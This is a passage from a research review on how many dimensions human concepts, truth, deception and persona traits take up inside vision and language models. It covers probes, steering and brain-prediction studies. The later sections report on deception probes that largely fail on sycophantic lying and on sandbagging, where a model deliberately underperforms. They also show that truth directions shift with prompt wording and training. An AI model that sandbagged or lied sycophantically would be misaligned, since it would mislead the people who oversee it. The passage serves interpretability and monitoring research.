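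Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, used the same ratings and the same layer of VGG-19, but pruned features instead of mixing them. For each category, they scored every feature by how much it helped to match the ratings, added features one at a time from best to worst, and stopped where the match was closest. This kept between 543 features (for vegetables) and 869 (for animals), and raised the variance explained in the animal ratings from 34 to 60 percent. Leaving aside the mixed set, only one feature was kept in all five categories, and about 1,500 were kept in none.

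Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that there is no core set of features, and that a large proportion are apparently irrelevant to human similarity judgements. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Picking each category's features at random would leave about 1,600 out of all five sets and probably put at most one or two in every set, which almost exactly matches the results. Animals and vehicles shared about 150 features, where chance would give 158. Only fruits and vegetables clearly overlapped, with about 160 shared features where chance would give 83. (The paper describes all the overlaps as above chance, but its estimate of chance seems too low for sets of this size.) Knowing which features matter for animals is therefore almost no help in predicting which matter for furniture, and many of the 1,500 unused features might matter for untested categories.

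Different features can still carry the same information, so the researchers also compared the subspaces. They described 50,000 other photographs using each set of features in turn, then compared the main directions of variation. The directions for fruits and vegetables correlated at 0.90, and those for fruits and vehicles at 0.14. The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so animals and furniture, at −0.62, are about as closely related as animals and vegetables, at 0.63, although the researchers interpreted the negative correlation as evidence of difference. Furniture did differ from the other categories in other comparisons, such as how the features grouped the photographs. The subspaces therefore differ, but less than the lists of features suggest.

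The relevant features even change within a category. Comparing a gorilla with a zebra may depend on overall body shape, while comparing it with another primate may depend on the face or hair. When Bavaresco and colleagues pruned separately for similar and dissimilar pairs of animals, the two sets of features had an overlap of 0.22, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.69 between two random halves of the similar pairs and 0.71 between two halves of the dissimilar pairs, so noise can't explain the lower figure.

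They fitted and tested the pruning on the same ratings, which inflates the improvement. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) tested pruning on held-out ratings instead. Pruning improved the predictions in all 12 cases, and different features again mattered for different categories.

It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single human subspace. Each kind of comparison might need only a few dimensions while all of them together need many, as in the example where 25 of 10,000 concepts are active at a time. Five categories already involved over 2,500 of the 4,096 features. That figure probably overstates the rank, because pruning can't combine features that carry the same information. Nobody knows how much the rank would grow with hundreds of categories.

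### Giving a network the same task as people

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, using 24,102 pictures of the 1,854 objects that people had judged. For each of 20 million triplets of pictures, they computed the dot product of the features for every pair, and counted the picture outside the pair with the highest dot product as the odd one out. They then fitted the same kind of model to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones.

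It took 70 dimensions to describe the network's choices and 68 to describe people's. The network used all 4,096 features for each choice, yet 70 dimensions accounted for 84 percent of the variance in its similarities. As with Jha and colleagues' check, the low human count doesn't show that people's representations are smaller than the network's.

The two sets of dimensions matched only partly. The best pair correlated at 0.80, and the correlations fell gradually across the other pairs. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95 percent of the network's full match with human similarity judgements, so the resemblance didn't depend on just a few dimensions.

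Raters sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear without knowing whether each came from humans or the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as being related to food. The network had more visual dimensions, such as roundness or greenness, and more mixed ones. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

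Some of the network's dimensions that seemed to match human ones turned out to represent different things. One looked like an animal dimension, but it was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some animals. Mahner and colleagues had checked the dimensions with heat maps of the relevant parts of pictures and with artificial pictures generated to maximize each dimension. Both checks generally supported the labels that people had given. The discrepancies appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures on which the human and network dimensions disagreed. A dimension's strongest examples can therefore fit its label even when the dimension represents something else. The network also often made the same choice as people for different reasons, so agreement in behaviour doesn't show that the dimensions match.

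### What networks share with each other

If many networks learn the same dimensions independently, people might have those dimensions too. Chen and Bonner tested this on more than 200,000 principal directions from networks with different starting weights, architectures or training tasks. They tried to predict each direction's values on 872 photographs from the activations of every other network in its group, and used the median correlation to measure how widely networks share the direction. They then repeated the procedure, replacing the other networks' activations with brain scans of eight people who had seen the photographs.

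Most directions scored close to zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Across all directions, the two scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 in the three groups of trained networks. Part of this correlation is because directions with more variance tend to score higher on both, and adjusting for their rank by variance reduced it to between 0.29 and 0.40. Hardly any directions were predicted well by the brain scans but not by other networks.

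Shared directions are few in number, but this doesn't measure their share of the variance, because the count weights every principal direction equally, including thousands with very little variance. Some of the low scores may also reflect a lack of data, since there were only 872 photographs for fitting and testing.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked what the shared dimensions represent. They described each of 162 networks with 50 dimensions, measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks, and showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People found no common theme in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most shared ones. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42 percent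 of human odd-one-out choices correctly, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. This advantage is real but modest, and both halves fall far below the 64 percent reached by models fitted directly to human choices.

The dimensions these networks share with each other are therefore largely the ones they share with people, but networks can also share dimensions that people don't. Chen and Bonner found that untrained networks also have dimensions in common, mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and that these resemble brain responses much less. They point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share that feature. In the 2025 odd-one-out study, five networks shared a visual bias that people did not.

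The networks also don't provide independent evidence, because they learned from photographs of things people care about, and researchers mostly chose them because they do tasks that people find useful. Their agreement might reflect that choice as much as it reflects vision in general. In the 162-network study, networks trained on narrow tasks such as removing noise from pictures had fewer widely shared dimensions.

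### What the network uses for its own task

Even if 20 dimensions predict human judgements, the other 4,000 or so may still matter for the network's own task. In the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less of the variance in the network's similarities the rest could explain. This loss was almost unrelated to how widely networks shared the dimension (a correlation of 0.01), so the dimensions that people mostly couldn't name contributed as much to the network's similarities as those they could. However, the loss doesn't directly measure a dimension's effect on the network's output.

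VGG-19's last layer turns 4,096 features into 1,000 scores, one for each class, and only the differences between scores affect the class probabilities. At most 999 dimensions of the feature space can therefore affect those probabilities. The 20 dimensions that predict similarity ratings are a small part of what the network could be using, and some of the information in them may not affect the class probabilities.

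Jha and colleagues showed that a network can classify pictures with few dimensions. They trained new versions of ResNet-18 with a narrow layer just before the output. On one set of 100 classes, a layer of eight dimensions reduced accuracy by only 1 percentage point. On a more varied set of 100, eight dimensions gave 81.1 percent accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for the full 512, and matching the full network took 64 dimensions. But these networks were trained with the narrow layer in place, and an ordinary network may spread the same information over many more dimensions.

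Researchers could measure the causal share directly by keeping only the part of each activation that predicts human ratings and testing how well the original network still classified, then removing that part and seeing what the network got wrong. With only the predictive part, the network would probably do badly on fine distinctions. VGG-19 has 1,000 classes, 398 of them animals, and learning to separate birds from rodents doesn't require a projection to keep two breeds of terrier apart. Jha and colleagues suggest that the remaining dimensions might contain low-level details, such as colour and orientation, that high-level tasks don't need. Some probably do, but others may contain information the network uses to tell the terriers apart, possibly including patterns that people can't see.

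## Do language models hold word meanings in a few directions?

To some extent, they do. When researchers build directions in a language model for scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, the directions overlap much as people's ratings on those scales do, and three dimensions account for roughly a third to a half of the variance among the directions. That share was lower in the larger of the two models. Other studies have found that about 20 dimensions of a model's activations can predict brain activity, and that 66 dimensions describe a model's judgements of objects fairly well. Those two numbers depend on the human data at least as much as on the models.

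### Axes made from antonyms

A semantic axis is a direction for a scale between two opposites. Subtracting the vector for "cruel" from the vector for "kind" gives a poor one, because the two words also differ in ways that have nothing to do with kindness, such as how common they are. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore averaged ten pairs of antonyms for each scale:

**d** = (1/10) Σⱼ (**a**ⱼ⁺ − **a**ⱼ⁻) / ‖**a**ⱼ⁺ − **a**ⱼ⁻‖

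Here **a**ⱼ⁺ and **a**ⱼ⁻ are the vectors of the two words in pair *j*. Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair the same weight. A word's score on the scale is the cosine of the angle between its vector and **d**.

Averaging reduces the peculiarities of each pair but doesn't remove them. Suppose the part of the difference that all pairs share has length 1, and each pair's peculiarities add a perpendicular part of length 2. If the peculiarities of ten pairs are unrelated, the average still contains a stray part of length 2/√10, or 0.63. Two axes whose true cosine is 0.5 would then appear to have a cosine of 0.36. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which builds axes for emotional scales in six language models, reports that their accuracy levels off only at around 50 words. Ten pairs provide 20, so the published overlaps between axes may be too low.

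The human ratings came from an online survey of 360 words, taken by 1,750 people who roughly matched the US population. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that the models store as single tokens, and dropped 12 of the 40 scales because they were near-duplicates, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few antonyms. They compared the ratings on the remaining 28 scales with the stored word vectors of Gemma 3 models of three sizes, which gave the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

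Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whitening, which multiplies each word vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Other researchers had used whitening to stop steering on one concept from affecting others. Here it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 percent. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap between axes is part of what the words mean, so removing it loses information. That is plausible, but whitening also magnifies low-variance directions, which may be mostly noise, and this alone could lower the correlations. Under both explanations, the high-variance directions contain information about human ratings, unlike the nearly inert ones at GPT-2's last layer.

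Stored word vectors are the input to the first layer, but researchers mostly monitor and steer models in the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the analysis there in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, using all 360 words and 32 scales. They gave the model four prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. They built the axes from ten antonym pairs as before, but without scaling the differences. In two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

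### Three components out of 32

Both papers then counted how much of the variation the three largest principal components account for.

| What varies | Share in three components | Share if the scales were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings on 32 scales | over half | 9% |
| Words' scores on 28 axes, stored vectors | 40–55% | 11% |
| Words' scores on 32 axes, middle layers | over 70% | 9% |
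| The 32 axes themselves, 3B model | over 45% | 9% |
| The 32 axes themselves, 70B model | over 33% | 9% |

The 32 axes can span at most 32 dimensions, just as the 28 scales can span at most 28, so it would be misleading to say that meaning takes up three of the smaller Llama's 3,072 dimensions or three of the larger one's 8,192. If the axes were perpendicular and equally long, any three of their principal directions would hold 3/32 of the variance, or about 9 percent. The measured shares are about five times that in the small model and three and a half times that in the large one, so the axes overlap substantially.

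The axes share a few broad themes, but most of the differences between them lie outside those themes. In the 70B model, up to two thirds of the variance among the axes lies outside the top three components. That averages about 2.3 percent for each of the other 29 dimensions, not much less than the 3.1 percent each would have if the axes were perpendicular.

The words' scores are more concentrated than the axes because the scores also depend on which words are in the list. Even perpendicular axes give correlated scores if the kind things in the list also tend to be soft. The words were chosen for a 1958 study because they varied widely on several other psychological measures, which probably strengthens the broad themes. But the choice of words can't explain the whole pattern. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlations between scores on different scales matched those in the survey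 at 0.82 for the survey words and 0.73 for the model's entire vocabulary. The cosines between the axes, which don't depend on a list of words, matched the survey correlations at 0.76.

It is unclear whether the lower share in the 70B model reflects a trend. If larger models represent more scales in separate directions, the share could be even lower in the much larger models that matter most for oversight. But this comparison covers only two models, measured at different relative depths, 30 percent of the way through the small one and 50 percent through the large one. The large model may also represent more details specific to individual words, which would add noise to axes built from ten pairs and make them look less alike than they are.

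The three components also only partly match Osgood's three factors. The largest is clearly evaluation in both people and models. In the stored vectors of the Gemma models, the second is closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" at the other. In the middle layers, the second and third components don't match the human ones individually, but the three together define a similar subspace. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also finds that good versus bad is the clearest dimension. It fits a two-dimensional subspace for emotion and reports that words' positions predict ratings of pleasantness better than arousal ratings, probably because how exciting something is depends more on context.

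None of these figures measures the share of variance in the activations that the axes hold. A random set of 32 dimensions would hold, on average, about 1 percent of that variance in the 3B model and 0.4 percent in the 70B model. Even if the axes held ten times as much, 90 percent or more of the variance would lie outside them.

### Steering one scale moves the others

If two axes overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word's activation **w** along a unit axis **f** by a third of its own length:

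**w**′ = **w** + 0.33 ‖**w**‖ **f**

The word's projection on another unit axis **g** then changes by 0.33 ‖**w**‖ (**f**·**g**), where **f**·**g** is the cosine between the axes. If the cosine is 0.3, the word moves along **g** by about a tenth of its length. This change follows from geometry; the experiment tested whether the model's answers shift in the same proportion.

They do. The researchers asked the model, for example, whether it associates "piano" more with soft or with hard, and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after steering "piano" towards beautiful. They changed the activations only at the word's own positions, so the steering couldn't directly force the answer. Across all pairs of axes, the cosine between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of the change in answers about one when steering along the other. In the earlier experiments on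 stored word vectors, steering along one of the most closely aligned axes shifted answers about the other by about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model, and by less in the larger ones.

Steering caused much less spillover in the 70B Llama than in the 3B model, but it also moved the target scale only about a tenth as much. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general and doesn't necessarily keep its concepts further apart. Alternatively, they may have intervened too late. By halfway through the network, the model may already have copied the information it uses about "piano" to later positions, which the steering doesn't reach.

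Pushing an activation along these directions can change the model's answers, but the push was large, at a third of the activation's length. The results don't measure how much an ordinary answer depends on the three dimensions the scales share.

Both papers suggest that this concentration could make models easier to audit. But the same overlap makes individual scores harder to interpret, since a word may score high on kindness partly because its meaning is associated with beauty. Whitening would reduce this effect, but the scores would then match what people mean by the scale less closely.

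### Predicting brain activity from 20 dimensions

Language models' activations can also predict activity in the brains of people listening to the same words. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) measures how many dimensions this prediction needs. It uses recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a half-hour podcast and three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and brain scans of eight people listening to stories. The activations come from five layers in each of five trained models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

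Their method, reduced-rank regression, looks for the few directions in activation space that best predict the recordings. If *X* contains the activations for each word and *Y* the recordings, it works as follows:

1. Fit a matrix *W* so that *XW* predicts *Y* as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Find the *k* main patterns in the predicted recordings *XW*, and collect them in a matrix *V*ₖ.
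3. Compute *WV*ₖ, whose *k* columns are the directions in activation space that produce those patterns.
4. Keep only the activations' projections on those directions, fit a new prediction from them, and test it on held-out recordings.

Paris and Finn raised *k* until accuracy reached 99 percent of its peak, for both weakly and strongly predictable recording sites. This took about 20 dimensions on average for the podcast and tens of dimensions for the other recordings, or 1 to 3 percent of the model's width. With the principal directions of the activations, it usually took hundreds of dimensions.

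Some of that gap is unsurprising, since principal directions are chosen without using brain data. But the gap does show that the directions that predict brain activity aren't simply the ones along which the activations vary most. As in GPT-2, a direction's variance is a poor guide to how useful it is.

The directions also transfer between people. The researchers found them using all participants but one, then fitted only the final prediction to the participant left out. This took about as few dimensions as before for the podcast and the stories, but more for the film. The directions aren't just fitted to one person's noise. But the participants in each dataset mostly heard the same material, so directions that reflect peculiarities of the story could transfer just as well as directions that reflect how people understand language. For example, the volume of the speech was easier to read from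 the brain-predictive directions than from the principal ones, even though the models had seen only a transcript. Directions learned on one dataset worked less well on another, but still better than transferred principal directions.

The word properties that the brain-predictive directions represent depend partly on how brain activity was recorded. Paris and Finn compared which properties were easier to read from these directions than from the principal ones. The results for the two electrode datasets had a correlation of 0.70 with each other, but −0.11 and −0.12 with the results for the brain scans. A single fixed set of human-relevant directions should have given more consistent results.

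A more basic problem is that the network with random weights also predicted brain activity, although it has learned nothing and so shouldn't contain human concepts. At its middle layer, it did better than chance at about 307,000 points in the scans, compared with 335,000 for trained GPT-2. The gap was much wider in the podcast recordings, with 128 electrodes against 467. These counts don't measure how accurate the predictions were. The random network still gives each word its own vector and marks the word's position. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that the position of words and the rate at which they arrive, along with other confounds, fully explain how well untrained models predict several such datasets.

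Some of the 20 or so dimensions may therefore represent timing, and Paris and Finn found that a word's position in its sentence was easier to read from the brain-predictive directions in all three datasets. They also found the low rank in all their models, including the random one, so low rank alone is not evidence that the dimensions represent human concepts. The image networks likewise had low counts even without human ratings. But confounds probably don't explain the whole match. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that the correlation between models and brain scans remains after reducing the number of dimensions and depends on training on human language.

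### Does noise set the limit?

Paris and Finn offer two explanations for the low rank and say they can't tell from their analysis which is correct. The recordings may contain only a few dimensions of usable signal, in which case the figure of 20 mainly reflects the limits of the electrodes and scanners. Or the models may lack some of what the brain represents.

Gauthaman and colleagues found thousands of reliable dimensions in visual cortex, which makes that explanation likely. They argue that estimates of the brain's dimensionality tend to reflect the number of stimuli and recording channels. Language may differ from vision, but their result allows a rough estimate. If responses to language followed the same power law over 10,000 dimensions, and the recordings had no noise, reaching 99 percent of the peak correlation (about 98 percent of the explained variance) would take around 320 dimensions.

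Noise can reduce 320 dimensions to 20 because the regression has to estimate more weights for each dimension added. Once the signal in a dimension is smaller than the error in its weights, including that dimension makes the predictions worse. Paris and Finn found that a few dimensions often predicted the brain better than the full activations did. They take this as a sign that the other dimensions contain little useful signal, but it would also happen if those dimensions contained real signals too weak to estimate from half an hour of speech.

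The count also depends on how the researchers treat the weakest signals. They left out groups of recording sites whose correlation with the predictions never exceeded 0.005. Including these groups raised the estimate by about 1,000 dimensions for some layers. Excluding them is reasonable, since a correlation that small is practically noise, but it means the method can't detect dimensions that matter only slightly.

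More data would help settle this. If the rank kept rising as researchers added hours of speech or repeated the same stories, noise was setting the limit. If it levelled off, as the number of dimensions in odd-one-out judgements did near 67, the limit would more likely come from what the model and the brain share.

### Judging objects like people

Models can also take the odd-one-out test. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements from each of two now-outdated models. For each judgement, ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and descriptions of three objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to these judgements that Hebart and colleagues had used for people.

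| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that 66 dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Most that any model could predict | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Dimensions needed for any one object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

All three columns have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues chose that number to match the human result. The choice was sensible, since accuracy stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models. But these dimensions fit the models' judgements less well than people's, leaving about a quarter of the models' predictable behaviour unexplained, compared with about a tenth of people's (third row).

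Most of the models' dimensions are easy to name. Several match dimensions that people have, such as those for animals, food and vehicles, and some divide human dimensions more finely, such as by separating livestock from wild animals. ChatGPT-3.5 lacked dimensions for colour and shape, and even Gemini, which was given the pictures, had none for red or black. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for about 4,442 words. So some of the dimensions people use may be missing from a language model or too weak to affect its answers.

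The rank of 30 in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) has a similar origin. The researchers took it from the human embedding of 128 objects and described each of 77 language models with 30 dimensions so that they could compare the models with people. They didn't try to find out how many dimensions the models use.

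The paper measured how well the two sets of 30 dimensions line up after the best possible rotation and scaling. In a few model families with published checkpoints, the models' dimensions explained on average 27 percent of the variance in the human ones before instruction training, and 37 percent after training on preferences between answers. Instruction training was the strongest predictor of a better match. Models with wider activations also tended to match people better (a correlation of 0.54), so extra dimensions don't seem to crowd out the human-like ones.

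Both studies used the models' answers, and similarities based on answers can differ considerably from similarities between activations. Du and colleagues compared the two for 48 objects in two open models and found a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. For Qwen2-VL, the similarities based on answers matched human judgements far better than those based on activations (0.70 against 0.42). The model may select or reweight part of its activations when it answers, much as researchers do when they fit a projection to human ratings.

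How researchers obtain the activations also matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model descriptions of objects, preceded by examples that paired descriptions with the right word. Similarities between the resulting activations predicted 52 percent of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 43 percent for older word vectors and a ceiling of about 68 percent. The 52 percent is a little over half of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and was reached without fitting anything to human choices. Errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture. But this comparison used the whole activation, and high-variance directions dominate such similarities, so it can't show how few of the model's dimensions would have been enough.

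## How many directions do truth and other safety-relevant concepts need?

A single direction can separate true statements from false ones if the statements are all of one simple kind. Covering different kinds of truth and lying takes more directions, and estimates range from 2 to about 15. These estimates mostly count the directions that help a particular probe, and the model may use more or fewer.

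### Training a truth probe

The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* start from labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researchers ran each statement through a language model and recorded the activation *h* at the full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. They subtracted the average activation *μ* and searched for the vector *w* that best predicts the labels under this formula:

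P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*)))

The truth direction is *w* scaled to length one. The researchers trained the probe on 70 percent of the statements and tested it on the rest. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

The table shows the share of the variance that lies along the truth direction at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the largest share along any direction perpendicular to the truth direction.

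| Statements | Truth direction | Largest remaining direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17% | 29% |
| One negated fact | 14% | 9% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29% | 18% |
| How many of 2 cities are in a country | 3.3% | 12% |
| How many of 5 cities are in a country | 1.1% | 43% |
| The same for 6 cities and two countries | 1.1% | 35% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 33% |
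| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% | 36% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28% |

Truth therefore accounts for a large share of the variance for simple facts, and about 1 percent or less for arithmetic and longer counts. Even the smallest share is about 20 times chance. But the statements in each set are nearly identical apart from the cities or numbers, and half of them are false. Ordinary text varies in many more ways, so truth presumably accounts for much less of its variance.

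A direction with a small share of the variance can still carry a strong signal. True and false equations with one operation separate clearly along a direction with 1 percent of the variance. With two or three operations, the share is only slightly lower, but the true and false equations overlap heavily.

### From one truth direction to several

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a truth direction found with one set of statements also worked for other topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier kind of truth classifier failed on negated statements. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures by adding a second direction.

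Their explanation uses two directions. Let **a** be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let **n** be the same difference for negated statements. Both can be built from two parts:

**g** = (**a** + **n**)/2 and **p** = (**a** − **n**)/2, so that **a** = **g** + **p** and **n** = **g** − **p**

The general part **g** points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity part **p** reverses when the statement contains "not". Both parts separate true from false affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those statements does not favor one part over the other.

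In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured a cosine of −0.415 between **a** and **n** in a small Qwen model. If the two are equally long, **p** makes up 71 percent of their squared length. A probe for affirmative statements should therefore fail badly on negated ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, where the general direction scores 0.95.

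The share of truth-related variance that each part explains changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, **p** explains about 38 percent at layer 7 and **g** about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explains about a third, and from layer 16 onward **g** explains more than **p**. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing. A probe from an early layer may therefore fail where one from a later layer works.

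Even in later layers, the direction doesn't carry over to every task. A probe trained on lists of two cities scores only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scores 0.82. So the activations for lists of five contain the information, but in a different direction.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt's wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one in many layers. Adding only the question hardly changed the direction, so part of the change may come from the model preparing to reply. The full prompt also let probes trained on two-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts, with a score of 0.96.

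*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned whether all models have a truth direction but found that truth probes generalised well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, help to reconcile such results. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on statements whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

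They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie in that setting because it violates the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, partly because the labels reverse true and false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem in tasks with two possible answers. If the instructions require a lie, a probe that tracks the required answer will score below 0.5 as a truth detector, even if the activations still contain the truth.

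One probe trained on all the datasets scored about as well on each as the best separate probes. A general truth direction therefore exists, but training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions that worked across all the datasets. After removing these shared directions, they found others that each worked on only one dataset. They chose how many to extract, so these numbers don't show how many truth directions there are.

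Their results also include a warning about cosines, which researchers often use to judge whether two directions are different. The activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and noise in the other dimensions can make two probes look unrelated when they make the same predictions. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one transferred to the other's data. Ying and colleagues then weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

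cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

This version explained 98 percent. A low plain cosine can therefore exaggerate how many separate truth directions a model has.

Training can also make the directions less similar. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. Overseers may therefore need to recheck a direction after each round of training.

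### Between two and fifteen dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly estimated how many dimensions are needed to predict whether an answer is correct. They tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Their method selects directions by how strongly those directions vary with the correctness labels. Predictions were best with two to eight dimensions, though one did nearly as well. In the largest model, one dimension scored 0.927 and two scored 0.951. In GPT-2, the score rose from 0.72 with one dimension to 0.76 with three, then fell to 0.62 with 32.

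Cho and colleagues take the fall as evidence that correctness isn't spread over many directions. This evidence is weak because, with only a few hundred questions, a real but faint signal can add more error than information, as with the brain recordings.

These subspaces also depended on the training data. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Training on several datasets raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested.

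Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a subspace in which deception probes transfer to new kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and a false report about insider trading. They built the subspace from the 100 largest principal directions of the training activations, repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the score on the new kind of deception.

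| Directions the probe uses | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| About 15 directions, chosen with labelled examples of the new deception | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 19 directions, chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Directions chosen by variance did far worse than the same number chosen with labelled examples. An overseer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have such examples, so the last row is more relevant. In that row, a language model described each direction from the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and judged how well the direction would generalise. This method recovered most of the possible improvement for insider trading but only a quarter of it for sandbagging.

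### Personas and refusal

Researchers find directions for character traits by comparing averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the usual formula to 53 traits:

**v** = average activation in responses that show the trait − average activation in responses that don't

These directions affect behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), adding one changed the target trait 3 to 10 times as much as adding either a random direction or a direction built from the same responses with shuffled labels.

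Persona directions overlap, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that together they form a low-dimensional space. The main evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). They told three models to play 275 roles, such as a jester or a reviewer, and asked them the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a vector for that role. Explaining 70 percent of the variance among these vectors took 4 principal directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

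The averaging removes most of the content of individual responses, so these low counts apply only to differences between characters. Lu and colleagues also measured activations in ordinary chat responses, where the persona components accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variance. The share expected by chance would be about 0.1 to 0.2 percent if that figure includes only the leading 4 to 19 components, but 5 to 10 percent if it includes the full set of several hundred.

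The largest persona direction was similar in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant, with the models' default character near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average default activation minus the average role vector. Steering away from the assistant end made models more willing to take on other identities.

Like truth directions, this axis depends on where researchers look for it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built it separately for 31 languages in a Qwen model. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs agreed at 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between languages. Languages with less text online generally had axes less similar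 to the English one, though Chinese, at 0.62, was an exception.

Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. Calibration is a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues proposed keeping activations above a minimum on the axis to stabilise the model's character. A minimum calibrated on English activations would alter the model's default state in all 30 other languages, but not in English.

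In 2024, researchers also described refusal as a single direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

### Counting dimensions by erasing a concept

Another way to count a concept's dimensions is to remove directions until no linear probe can recover it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

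1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Remove each vector's component along the classifier's direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

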